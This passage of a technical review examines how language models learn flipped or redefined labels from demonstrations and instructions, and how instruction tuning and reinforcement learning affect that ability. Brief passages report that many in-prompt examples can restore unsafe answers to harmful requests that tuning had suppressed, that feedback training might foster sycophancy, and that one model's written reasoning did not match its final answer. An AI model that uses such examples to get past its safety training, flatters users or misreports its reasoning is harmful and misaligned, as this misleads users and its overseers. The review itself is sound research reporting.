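| α = 0.5, prior −8 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Doubling the prior multiplies the break-even point by 2^(1/(1−α)), which is 2 for the ideal learner, 4 when α is 0.5, and 16 when α is 0.75. The paper doesn't report its fitted values of α or γ, so the example shows how the formula behaves but doesn't show how many examples a real model needs.

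### How well the formula fits

In the main tests, the model had to say whether it would make a given statement, after seeing demonstrations written in the persona of, for instance, a psychopathic or narcissistic character. Half of the right answers were "Yes" and half "No", so the model couldn't succeed by repeating one word. The researchers used up to 128 demonstrations and averaged the results of 100 prompts at each length. Most of the results come from Llama 3.1 8B, with checks on two other models of similar size.

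They also changed the prior directly through activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal state. In the formula, steering with strength m adds a·m to the log-odds, where a is a constant fitted to the data. In the illustrative case with α = 0.5 and a prior of −4, steering that adds 2 nats would lower the break-even point from 16 examples to 4. The measured curves shifted this way at moderate strengths, but very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance.

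The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data left out of the fitting, and 0.97 for the break-even points. This is impressive for a formula with four fitted numbers, but the test was easier than it sounds because the researchers left out only a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and fitted the formula to the others at every prompt length. This tested whether the formula could fill in gaps between steering strengths, but not whether it could predict the effect of 100 examples from the effect of the first ten, which someone planning a long prompt would want to know.

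The fit also describes averages, and averaging can itself produce diminishing returns. For example, every model could be an ideal learner and every prompt could start at log-odds of −4, with each example adding 2 nats in half of the prompts and 0.2 in the other half. The first group would reach a probability of one half after 2 examples and the second after 20. The average probability would reach about one half after 4 examples, but only three quarters after 20. Mixing easy and hard prompts could therefore explain some of the slowdown in the fitted curves.

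### A user who corrects the model three or four times

In the illustrative case with α = 0.5 and prior log-odds of −4, three corrections raise the probability of "cold" from 0.02 to 0.09, and a fourth raises it to 0.12. The user would probably conclude that the model was ignoring the corrections, although the log-odds had moved halfway to even odds.

Larger models may need fewer examples. In *Belief Dynamics*, Llama 3.1 70B began to match a persona after only a few. Flipped labels take more examples than personas, so a few probably won't be enough when a user swaps "hot" and "cold".

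A correction may also be weaker evidence than a clean demonstration. The formula assumes that every label in the prompt follows the convention. In a chat, the model's mistakes stay in the text, so after three corrections the prompt contains three urgent messages that the model called "hot" and the user then called "cold". A capable assistant should treat the correction as replacing the mistake, but a model that only counted labels would count three of each. Pasting in thirty already sorted messages would avoid this problem and provide far more evidence.

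Arbitrary labels should be much quicker to learn because the model has little prior to overcome. With b near zero, the formula puts the model past break-even from the first example. The formula probably describes the first few examples badly, though. When α is 0.5, it predicts that the second example adds only about 40% as much evidence as the first. Gao and Gao found that nearly the reverse happens in Qwen3-4B because its gate opens when a label repeats. A user whose labels are "kip" and "dov" may get little benefit from one example of each but a lot from two.

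### Hundreds of examples

Early work on in-context learning was limited by short prompts. During that period, Kossen and colleagues found that performance on flipped labels levels off as examples are added. In 2024, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues studied prompts with many more examples in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, including a task that flipped the sentiment labels for financial news. Liu cites their work as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases.

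*Belief Dynamics* reused the task with Llama 3.1 8B. The demonstrations rotate the three labels, "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative", so that each takes on another's meaning. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the probability of the rotated label. So a small model can keep learning rotated labels well beyond a handful of examples, and short prompts may have caused some of the early levelling-off.

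A high correlation doesn't settle whether the gap closes completely, because the curve could still end slightly short. Kossen and colleagues found the gap mainly in the model's certainty. The formula can't represent a permanent shortfall, since its probability always approaches 1 as the number of examples grows.

Results from a simpler setting give some reason to expect language models to need more examples than an ideal learner would. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers to fit curves to noisy points and compared them with the best possible Bayesian method. The transformers needed at most 10% more examples than that method to reach modest accuracy, and about 45% more to reach the highest accuracy they achieved. Their predictions kept improving as the prompt got longer, but the gap between them and the Bayesian method's predictions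 stopped shrinking after a few examples.

Joo and Klabjan attribute this to an error that more examples don't remove. Suppose the ideal method's error after t examples is 1/√t and the transformer's is always 0.05 higher. These figures are invented, but the formula follows one of their approximations. To reach an error of 0.5, the ideal method needs 4 examples and the transformer needs 5. To reach 0.1, they need 100 and 400. The ideal method reaches 0.05 after 400 examples, but the transformer never does. Larger models and longer training prompts reduced the extra error without changing this pattern.

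The curves had no ordinary meaning to override, so the study bears only indirectly on flipped labels. It does distinguish slow learning from error that remains however many examples the model sees, two problems that look alike in a short prompt. If the model is only learning slowly, a user who keeps adding examples will eventually get reliable labels, but if some error always remains, the model will keep mislabelling borderline messages.

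More examples can also fail to help or make results worse. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) filled the prompts of seven instruction-tuned models and found that many did worse near the end of the maximum length. They left the last tenth out of their analysis. Liu found that when every demonstration had the same label, Pythia-1B still got none of the opposite class right after 16 demonstrations, although by then it was also doing worse with balanced labels.

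### Evidence against a strict Bayesian reading

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests for the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the examples carries no information. For example, a model might give "cold" a probability of 0.7 for the next urgent message, then invent labels for 20 more urgent messages and predict again with those added to the prompt. The new probability will be above 0.7 in some runs and below it in others, but the average over many runs should still be 0.7, because the model has received no new information.

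In Falck and colleagues' main test, each model saw 50 flips of a coin with a known bias, then generated either 25 or 100 more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner when generating 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they left that range more often when generating 100. Most models also failed a test with random numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed one with short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. In a separate check, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as they saw more flips. Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the Bayesian hypothesis.

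The results rule out exact Bayesian inference, at least for those models and tasks. The researchers acknowledge that an approximate learner would also fail on long runs. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 22% chance of making at least one over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. The test also feeds a model its own output, whereas labelling examples in a conversation come from the user.

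In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test by asking Llama 3.1 8B to answer each multiple-choice question repeatedly. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift. They point out that settled averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it.

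This seems to be the opposite of the coin-flip result, where only long runs drifted. The difference may arise because the coin-flip prompts already contained 50 results, while the multiple-choice prompts contained no earlier answers to the question. If so, a model's predictions are least consistent when it has only a few examples, as is usually the case when a user has just introduced a convention.

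### What the curves can predict

An approximate account could still be useful if it predicted how behaviour changes with the number of examples. The law that Arora and colleagues derive from Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the right answer after n examples as

p = (P₊^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) ρ₋) / (P₊^(Kn) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) ρ₋)

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior weights of the demonstrated task and its rival, P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that each task gives to the right answer, and K measures how efficiently the model uses examples. The log-odds of the two tasks are

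ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn ln(P₊/P₋).

If P₊ is 0.95, P₋ is 0.35, K is 1 and the prior log-odds are −4 (again, illustrative values), each example adds about one nat of evidence, and the two tasks are equally likely after 4 examples. At that point p is 0.65, and it then rises towards 0.95. Unlike in the law from *Belief Dynamics*, evidence here grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the probability can level off below 1.

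Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian law and three non-Bayesian laws to the first 5% of each learning curve from small models trained from scratch, then predicted the rest. The Bayesian law had the lowest error, 0.049, and the next best had 0.062. When they fitted all the data from real models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the four laws had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and a non-Bayesian law did slightly better than the Bayesian one. They therefore say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

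A good fit also can't show which Bayesian law is right, and the choice matters for long prompts. If the prior is twice as strong, a user needs twice as many examples under Arora and colleagues' law, but four times as many under the other law when α is 0.5.

The advantage of the Bayesian law is that researchers can interpret its terms and see which ones a change to the model affects. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on unsafe behaviour, including answers to harmful requests. Instruction tuning lowered the prior for such behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back.

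## How training makes models more or less adaptable

Instruction tuning can make a model better at learning a new label but worse at using a familiar one with a new meaning. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM base models with Flan-PaLM, the same models after Google fine-tuned them on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 8-billion-weight Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 percentage points higher than the PaLM model of the same size and nearly matched the 62-billion-weight PaLM. With familiar labels flipped, the best base models mostly followed the demonstrations, while no Flan-PaLM model did better than guessing.

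In Gao and Gao's terms, tuning may have increased both R, the influence of the demonstrations, and P, the influence of the words' ordinary meaning, but increased P more. A model would then get better at using an arbitrary label such as "kip" and worse at using "cold" with its meaning reversed. Wei and colleagues conclude essentially this, although Qwen3-4B showed no such imbalance.

P may have grown in Flan-PaLM because of the training data. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* points out that instruction-tuning examples usually define the task twice, through an instruction and through labels with their ordinary meanings. A model can do well on such examples without using the demonstrations.

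Other instruction-tuned models do override their priors. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did so with flipped labels, although Wei and colleagues couldn't compare it with its own base model. When Wang and colleagues tested image models, the instruction-tuned ones often gave the right count in a surprising picture a probability near zero, but 16 demonstrations raised it substantially. The form of the evidence may also matter. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models less likely to accept terse statements that contradicted their knowledge, though a coherent passage could still persuade them. A flipped label given without explanation is also terse, so models may resist it for the same reason.

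### Drawing out a skill and steering to something new

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of in-context learning. One is to draw out a skill the model already has, such as translation, where the examples mainly show what to do. The other requires *in-context steerability*, the ability to use new information in the prompt to move away from the model's prior. One of the paper's examples is writing an email in a particular user's style, where the model should start with many possible styles and narrow them down as it sees more of the user's writing. Learning a private labelling convention requires the same ability.

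To measure steerability, the researchers assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Many tasks consist of one person's answers, such as their replies to a survey or their choices between chatbot responses. Others contain poems in a particular format or numbers drawn at random from a distribution. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats with each instruction-tuned model and kept the best result, so an unsuitable format is unlikely to explain a poor score.

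Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons, raised it in 7, and made no significant difference in 33 (the published counts add up to 75). Two of the seven improvements were in predicting a person's preferences between chatbot replies, which is close to what developers train assistants on. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, however, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2.

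Instruction tuning worsened the models' probabilities more consistently than their accuracy. Sorensen and colleagues measured loss, the average negative log-probability a model gives to the actual answer. For Gemma and Qwen, loss was higher after instruction tuning in all 50 multiple-choice and numerical comparisons. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from 0.22 to below 0.02.

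On the five held-out multiple-choice tasks, the average accuracy of base and instruction-tuned models differed by only about 1%, but the tuned models' loss was more than twice as high. The harm from tuning on those tasks was therefore mostly overconfidence. This would still matter in the inbox, because if the model gave "hot" a probability of 0.98 whenever it was wrong, a program that asks the user about uncertain messages would rarely ask about the mistakes.

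### Three possible explanations

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create priors too strong for demonstrations to overcome, that developers may optimise too heavily for tasks with a single right answer, or that models may overfit to particular benchmarks. They didn't test these explanations directly.

There is a theoretical reason to expect strong priors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards preferred answers while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. Suppose that one answer earns Δ more reward than another, and that β is larger when the penalty is weaker. The ideal result of this training is

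new odds = old odds × e^(βΔ).

In log-odds, training adds βΔ. If the reward difference is 0.5 and β is 2, it adds one nat, and an even choice becomes a 73% preference. If β is 10, it adds five nats, and the preference exceeds 99%. A small difference in the reward can therefore become a strong prior. If all five nats carried over to a prompt with demonstrations, and each demonstration supplied one nat of evidence, the user would need five more examples just to cancel the effect of training. (These values are illustrative.)

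Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how such training affects steerability. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models towards one side, then instructed them to answer according to one side or the other. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. Each model had twelve separate training runs, one for each side of the six cultural differences.

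Prompts could easily steer the models at first. As training continued, the models increasingly gave the answer of the side they were trained on, even when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. This happened with supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, with reinforcement learning on Llama, and with preference tuning on GPT-4.1 mini. It also happened on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training data.

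The models also became worse at recognising which answer expressed a given value. Dierking and colleagues then trained the least steerable Llama models only on recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained preferences when the prompt didn't specify a side.

Restoring steerability did not require weakening the prior, since the models could have a strong default and still set it aside on request. This suggests that a strong prior is not the whole problem. But the recognition and steering prompts were worded similarly, so some of the recovery may be due to practice with that wording. Some models that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, which suggests that the early losses were partly specific to multiple-choice questions. The study also steered models with written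 instructions rather than demonstrations.

Sorensen and colleagues also trained base models on about 3,900 sequences of ordinary knowledge and skill tasks, which have one right answer. Loss on the held-out multiple-choice steerability tasks fell by about 13%. This is limited evidence that a modest amount of such training doesn't harm steerability. Developers train commercial assistants on far more data, though, so heavy optimisation could still harm it. Neither study tested whether overfitting to benchmarks reduces steerability.

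### Training on arbitrary labels

Symbol tuning removes the shortcuts in ordinary instruction tuning. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* used 22 language datasets, such as reviews labelled by sentiment. The researchers removed the instruction from each training prompt, replaced the labels with symbols drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and letter combinations, and included 2 to 10 demonstrations of each class. The model had to predict the symbol for a new input. Since a symbol's meaning changed from one prompt to the next, the model could learn it only from the demonstrations.

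The researchers symbol-tuned Flan-PaLM and tested the model on 11 new tasks, using symbols that hadn't appeared in training. This table gives percentage accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Prompt | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default labels and an instruction | 63.9 → 57.6 | 74.3 → 75.5 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
| Default labels only | 61.6 → 54.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 77.4 → 78.8 |
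| Arbitrary labels and an instruction | 42.4 → 58.2 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 |
| Arbitrary labels only | 44.2 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The largest gains came when the prompt stated the task but used arbitrary labels, as when a user explains that "kip" and "dov" sort messages by urgency without saying which label means urgent. The smallest model also gained, but it lost 6 to 7 points with ordinary labels, and the researchers suspect that it overfitted.

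Symbol tuning also raised agreement with flipped labels by 26.5 points in the smallest model and 34.0 in the largest, although the training contained no flipped labels. Average agreement was still not significantly better than guessing. It was similar to or somewhat better than in the original PaLM models, so symbol tuning mostly restored what instruction tuning had removed. This makes sense if the model learned to treat every label as a symbol. It would no longer treat "cold" as meaning unimportant, but would still need to learn from the demonstrations that it means urgent.

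Symbol tuning required modest computing. A thousand training steps, enough for most of the benefit, took about 16 minutes on 64 of Google's chips for the smallest model and 6 hours on 512 chips for the largest. When symbol-tuning data was mixed with ordinary instruction data, making it 16% of the mixture was enough to improve results with arbitrary labels considerably, but agreement with flipped labels kept rising as its share grew. Training on only one or two datasets improved results with arbitrary labels but harmed results with ordinary ones.

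### Training on one source at a time

Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning, which teaches a model to adjust its predictions as it sees more from the same source. Each training sequence starts with a description of the source, such as a particular person's survey answers, followed by many of that source's inputs and outputs in random order. The model trains only on predicting the outputs. For the first output, it has only the description to guide it, so it does best by spreading its probability over the plausible answers. For later outputs, it can use the earlier answers to narrow the range. The researchers drop the description from a fifth of the sequences, so the model must work out the task from the examples.

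The researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to base models and tested the results on data from new sources. Compared with the base model, the method lowered loss in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. It raised accuracy in only 3, lowered it in 2 and left it about the same in 10, so it improved the probabilities much more than the answers. Training on only the first output of each sequence gave nearly the same loss and accuracy on these tasks, so practice in updating from earlier examples may not be the main source of the improvement.

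Spectrum Tuning can also restore steerability to an instruction-tuned model. When applied to instruction-tuned weights, it cut multiple-choice loss by more than half, to below that of the unmodified base models. Like the recovery in Dierking and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that instruction tuning suppresses steerability without destroying it.

Spectrum-tuned models are less useful as general assistants than instruction-tuned models. They generally performed worse than instruction-tuned models on standard tests, and about as well as base models. They also often failed to follow precise requests, such as a limit of five words. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that the best chat performance and the best steerability fundamentally conflict, in which case developers might need a separate model for each.

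### Fine-tuning on the user's own examples

Symbol tuning and Spectrum Tuning prepare a model for conventions it hasn't seen. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* instead trains the model on the task it will perform. Each training sequence contains several of the available examples, and the model learns to predict their labels. When the model labels a new input, the prompt again includes some of these examples, so the model can use both them and its updated weights.

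On 23 difficult reasoning tasks with 30 labelled examples each, the 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 model got 64.6% right with demonstrations alone, 62.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 72.3% with the two combined. The 2-billion-weight model scored 37.2%, 27.3% and 55.3% respectively. With about 150 examples, the larger model reached 81.8% with the combined method but still got 64.2% with demonstrations alone. On the flipped "Yes" and "No" task, where fine-tuning had already helped, adding a sentence that explained the flip gave a further significant improvement.

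This goes beyond learning within a conversation, because each new task requires more training and its own set of weights. LoRA reduces this burden by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a much smaller set of additional ones. With 30 examples, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 67.6% with LoRA and 68.8% when all its weights were trained. A service could in principle store a set of additional weights for each user, but it would have to retrain them whenever the user changed the convention.

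### Training models to use corrections

Users often correct a model in words instead of giving it labelled examples. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, trained models to make better use of such corrections. A "student" model attempts a problem, and a program checks its answer. If the answer is wrong, a "teacher" model comments on the mistake without revealing the solution, and the student tries again. The same model can fill both roles because the teacher is shown the correct solution. The student receives a reward if it answers correctly within a fixed number of turns.

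The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on mathematics, then gave it feedback on other kinds of problems. Its average score on abstract puzzles, competitive programming and linguistic puzzles rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Two thirds of that gain came from the linguistic puzzles, where its score rose from 42% to 56%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded single attempts at mathematics problems, left the average at 31.9%.

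In one example, the original model repeated its wrong answer exactly after a detailed correction, while the trained model revised its approach and eventually solved the problem. A user who has told an assistant three times that "cold" means urgent would want it to revise its approach too.

After the training, the average score on ten tasks without a teacher, including games, mazes and film recommendations, rose from 46.9% to 51.7%, but the score for code editing fell from 21.3% to 18.7%. Klissarov and colleagues also ask whether the training could encourage sycophancy, which is agreeing with users regardless of the facts. This concern is reasonable because the teacher in their experiments always had the right solution, so the student got little practice in deciding when to reject a correction. Users can be wrong about many things, though they are normally right about what their own labels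 mean.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train models that reason at length before answering. Several studies suggest that these models are worse at picking up unusual rules. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), models had to infer the rules of modified games. Most scored above 90% on normal rules. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, but their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles and found that models including OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-32B sometimes ignored the new conditions and fell back on familiar reasoning.

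The training or the act of writing out the reasoning could explain these results. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) provides evidence for the second explanation. When models had to learn a pattern from demonstrations, reasoning before answering often made them less accurate, partly because it put more text between the demonstrations and the answer. Models trained for long reasoning used 40 times as many tokens but did no better than ordinary models that answered directly. But reasoning doesn't always prevent override. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that a model with 8 billion weights followed flipped labels on tasks with a fixed set of answers when it reasoned step by step.

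Comparing successive training stages shows more clearly what reinforcement learning contributes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked OLMo 2 models to produce answers in specified proportions and measured how far the results were from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Reinforcement learning increased the distance, but most of the increase came from the earlier stages. Producing answers in set proportions is a different skill from following a user's labels, however.

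The effect of reinforcement learning on adaptability depends on what it rewards. Klissarov and colleagues used it to make a model more responsive to corrections, and *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) used it to reward replies that fit a user's implied preferences. After the *PersonaMem-v2* training, a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion weights chose the right reply 53.8% of the time, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat.

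None of these studies tests how the same model responds to flipped labels before and after it learns to reason. Researchers could run this test on the intermediate versions of Olmo 3.

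## Stating a convention in words, and changing it later

A user can state a convention directly, such as "cold means urgent and hot means it can wait", and expect the assistant to apply it from then on. This should be easier than learning from examples with flipped labels, because the model has the complete rule from the start. But the words keep their ordinary meanings, and later parts of the conversation can support or undermine the rule.

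### Redefining π

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Redefine, one of the eleven winning tasks, gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning and then tests the model with a simple question about it. A typical prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must choose whether its first digit is 4, which follows the new definition, or 3, which follows the usual one. People who checked a sample of the 1,244 questions agreed with the intended answer every time.

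In every model family, the smallest model scored above chance and the largest scored lower than the smallest. In more than half of the families, the largest model scored at or below chance. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt.

A follow-up by Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the contest's tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had more training than any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, accuracy fell with size and then recovered. Redefine wasn't one of them, but a single solved example in the prompt was enough to stop the decline. This table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50:

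| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefinition only | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| With one solved example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| With one example that includes written reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

The example raised the largest model's accuracy by 25 points. It was a different question from the same set, so it didn't supply the answer. It may have helped mainly by showing that the model should take such instructions literally, which is closer to task recognition than to task learning.

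The smallest models may also have understood the task less well than their scores suggest. The prompt about π contains the digit 4 but not the digit 3, so a model that favoured text from the prompt would get the right answer without using the definition.

### Asking for the opposite answer

In more recent tests, larger models did better at a related task. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models to classify the sentiment of a text and return the opposite label. This is in effect a flipped convention stated in words, with no demonstrations. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

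The researchers counted how often a model ignored the instruction. To leave out texts that the model couldn't classify anyway, they used only those it labelled correctly under an ordinary instruction:

failure rate = P(true label under the flipped instruction | true label under the ordinary instruction).

The table gives this rate in per cent, averaged over three wordings of the instruction:

| Model | Informal posts | Film reviews | Financial news |
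|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 96 | 94 | 98 |
| 2B | 90 | 84 | 94 |
| 4B | 29 | 37 | 33 |
| 9B | 20 | 50 | 57 |
| 27B | 3 | 9 | 2 |

The smallest models almost always ignored the instruction to give the opposite label, while the largest followed it nearly as accurately as the ordinary instruction. On informal posts, the largest model chose the opposite label for 90.0% of texts, compared with 90.2% accuracy under the ordinary instruction. The figures were 86.0% and 92.0% for film reviews, and 97.3% and 99.5% for financial news.

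The 9-billion-weight model did worse than the 4-billion one on two of the three datasets, and its results depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. On financial news, its failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three instructions, so one wording must have worked nearly every time while another usually failed. Larger models didn't always do better on other tasks either. When told to return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem, the largest model failed to do so on 18% of one set of problems, compared with 5% for the 9-billion model.

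These results don't show that the trend on Redefine has reversed, because the study covers only one family of models and uses a different task. In its task, a model can judge sentiment as usual and swap the label at the end, whereas Redefine requires it to reason with a new meaning. But swapping at the end would be enough for a user who has swapped "hot" and "cold".

### Announcing the flip before giving examples

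A user might state the rule and also give examples. In an appendix, Kossen and colleagues tested three instructions placed before demonstrations with flipped labels. In one, they told the model that "negative" meant "positive" and vice versa. In another, they told it to flip the meaning of all answers, and in the third, they told it to ignore all prior knowledge.

The announcements worked best for the largest Llama 1 model and a 40-billion-weight Falcon model on movie reviews, and the two that described the flip helped most. They improved results when there were few demonstrations. Performance sometimes dipped as more demonstrations were added, possibly because the announcement was losing its influence. With many demonstrations, the announcements made no difference. The largest Llama 2 model benefited surprisingly little.

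If announcing the flip works like giving the model extra evidence at the start, enough examples will eventually make it redundant, so it isn't necessarily a problem when the announcement stops helping. But that redundancy doesn't explain why the models still did worse with flipped labels than with default labels, whether or not the prompt announced the flip.

Kossen and colleagues suspected that a more capable model might flip all its answers on instruction alone, and the largest Qwen3.5 model now comes close. They were less sure that an announcement would help such a model learn from flipped examples. Farajidizaji and Raina gave their models no examples, so their results don't show whether it would.

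### One later sentence can undo a rule

Users don't always follow their own conventions. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested how well a model follows a redefinition when a later sentence supports or contradicts it. They made 870 ordered pairs from 30 common words, including "hot" and "cold", and tested only the 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5.

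In one example, the prompt contains an instruction to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse", followed by a sentence to complete, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all word pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the substituted word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered the probability of the ordinary word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%.

The researchers then inserted one more sentence between the redefinition and the test, without saying that it had anything to do with the rule. Its effect depended on how it related to the redefinition:

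| Redefinition | Inserted sentence | Word the test calls for under the rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | letter | almost none |
| "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | letter | model returns to "mouse" |
| "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | mouse | model returns to "letter" |
| "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | mouse | "mouse" becomes less likely, but "letter" doesn't replace it |

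If this carries over to the inbox, a user who has said that "cold" means urgent could undo the rule by calling a message "hot" and saying it needs an answer today. A comment about cold weather would only weaken the rule.

Simple repetition could explain part of this, because in both reversals the inserted sentence contains the word that became more likely. But in the last row, the inserted sentence contains "mouse" and made "mouse" less likely. The inserted sentences also had little effect when the prompt contained no redefinition. So the model seems to combine the sentence with the rule, though Goworek and Dubossarsky didn't examine how it does this internally.

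Some reversals may also not be mistakes, because an instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" doesn't forbid the model from calling a mouse a mouse. The researchers acknowledge that they asked for a change in interpretation but measured which word the model produced. A private labelling rule is clearer on this point because it specifies which word to produce. Many of the pairs also mix parts of speech, such as a noun with a verb, which makes some of the sentences ungrammatical as well as odd.

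### When the assistant's own replies break the rule

Contrary evidence can also come from the assistant's own replies. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) began each conversation with an instruction for every later answer, such as to reply "USA" or to translate the question into Russian. They then inserted 1 to 50 exchanges in which the assistant broke the instruction, for example by replying "EU" or translating into French, and the user did not comment. Finally, they asked another question to see whether the model would follow the instruction or the pattern.

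When the instruction called for a fixed word or phrase, the 13 models tested followed it 27% of the time on average. After three contrary replies, only six of them still followed it more than half the time. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights followed the instruction 99% of the time, and the largest Qwen3 model 1%. Scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge didn't significantly predict these results. When the instruction called for a full response, such as a translation, the average was 43%.

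The researchers checked whether the difference came from having to engage with the question or from the variety of the replies. In one follow-up test, they told three models to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", but all the earlier replies said "economics". The models behaved much as they did with fixed phrases. In another test, the models had to write a few sentences on a set topic, whatever the question was, and they resisted the pattern at least as well as in the translation tasks. Varied replies therefore seem to help models follow an instruction more than engaging with the question does.

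This is a problem for labelling, because labels are short and repetitive. If an assistant files the first few urgent messages under "hot" and the user doesn't object, those replies could make it more likely to keep doing so. However, the test is harsher than most real inboxes, because every earlier reply was the same wrong word, while an inbox would usually contain both labels.

The content of the instruction mattered too. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-phrase instructions 87% of the time when the phrase was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, and 6% of the time when it was false or expressed the opposite. Models may likewise stop following a convention sooner if it contradicts the ordinary meaning of a word. However, none of the phrases was a flipped label.

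Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's rate from 17% to 64% with fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% with longer responses. For Hermes-4, a model with 70 billion weights, the rates rose from 2% to 68% and from 4% to 60%. But Hermes-4's written reasoning didn't always determine its answer. In one case, the reasoning ended with "USA" as the reply to give, but the model replied "EU".

In another case, Hermes-4 reasoned that the user had asked for Russian but had received French translations 43 times, so the instruction was probably a mistake. This inference has some basis, since a person who accepts the wrong language dozens of times may well have stopped caring about the instruction. Following the pattern is easier to call an error after only one or two contrary replies, which the user may not have noticed.

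Asking a model whether it will follow a rule isn't a reliable check. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time, but it followed it 93% of the time in the same test.

### When the labels switch

Users also change their conventions on purpose. Kossen and colleagues simulated this by changing what the labels meant partway through a prompt. One version had N demonstrations with default labels, then N with flipped labels. Another reversed this order, and a third alternated between the two kinds of label.

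After 2N demonstrations, all three prompts contained the same amount of evidence for each convention, but the models favoured whichever convention had come last. They had begun to adjust as soon as the labels changed. A learner that weighed all the examples equally would have made the same predictions for all three prompts. Since the prior was also the same, the difference had to come from the order of the examples.

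Suppose a learner favours recent examples, so that each example starts as one unit of evidence and loses 10% of its remaining weight with every later example. After ten default labels and then ten flipped ones, the default labels count for about 2.3 units and the flipped ones for 6.5. The learner would switch after only five flipped examples, whereas one that weighed all examples equally would still be tied after ten.

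If the weight halved each time instead, the learner would adapt faster but would also be easy to mislead. After a long run of consistent labels, one contrary example would be enough to produce a tie. (These rates are invented, and Kossen and colleagues didn't fit a formula of this kind.)

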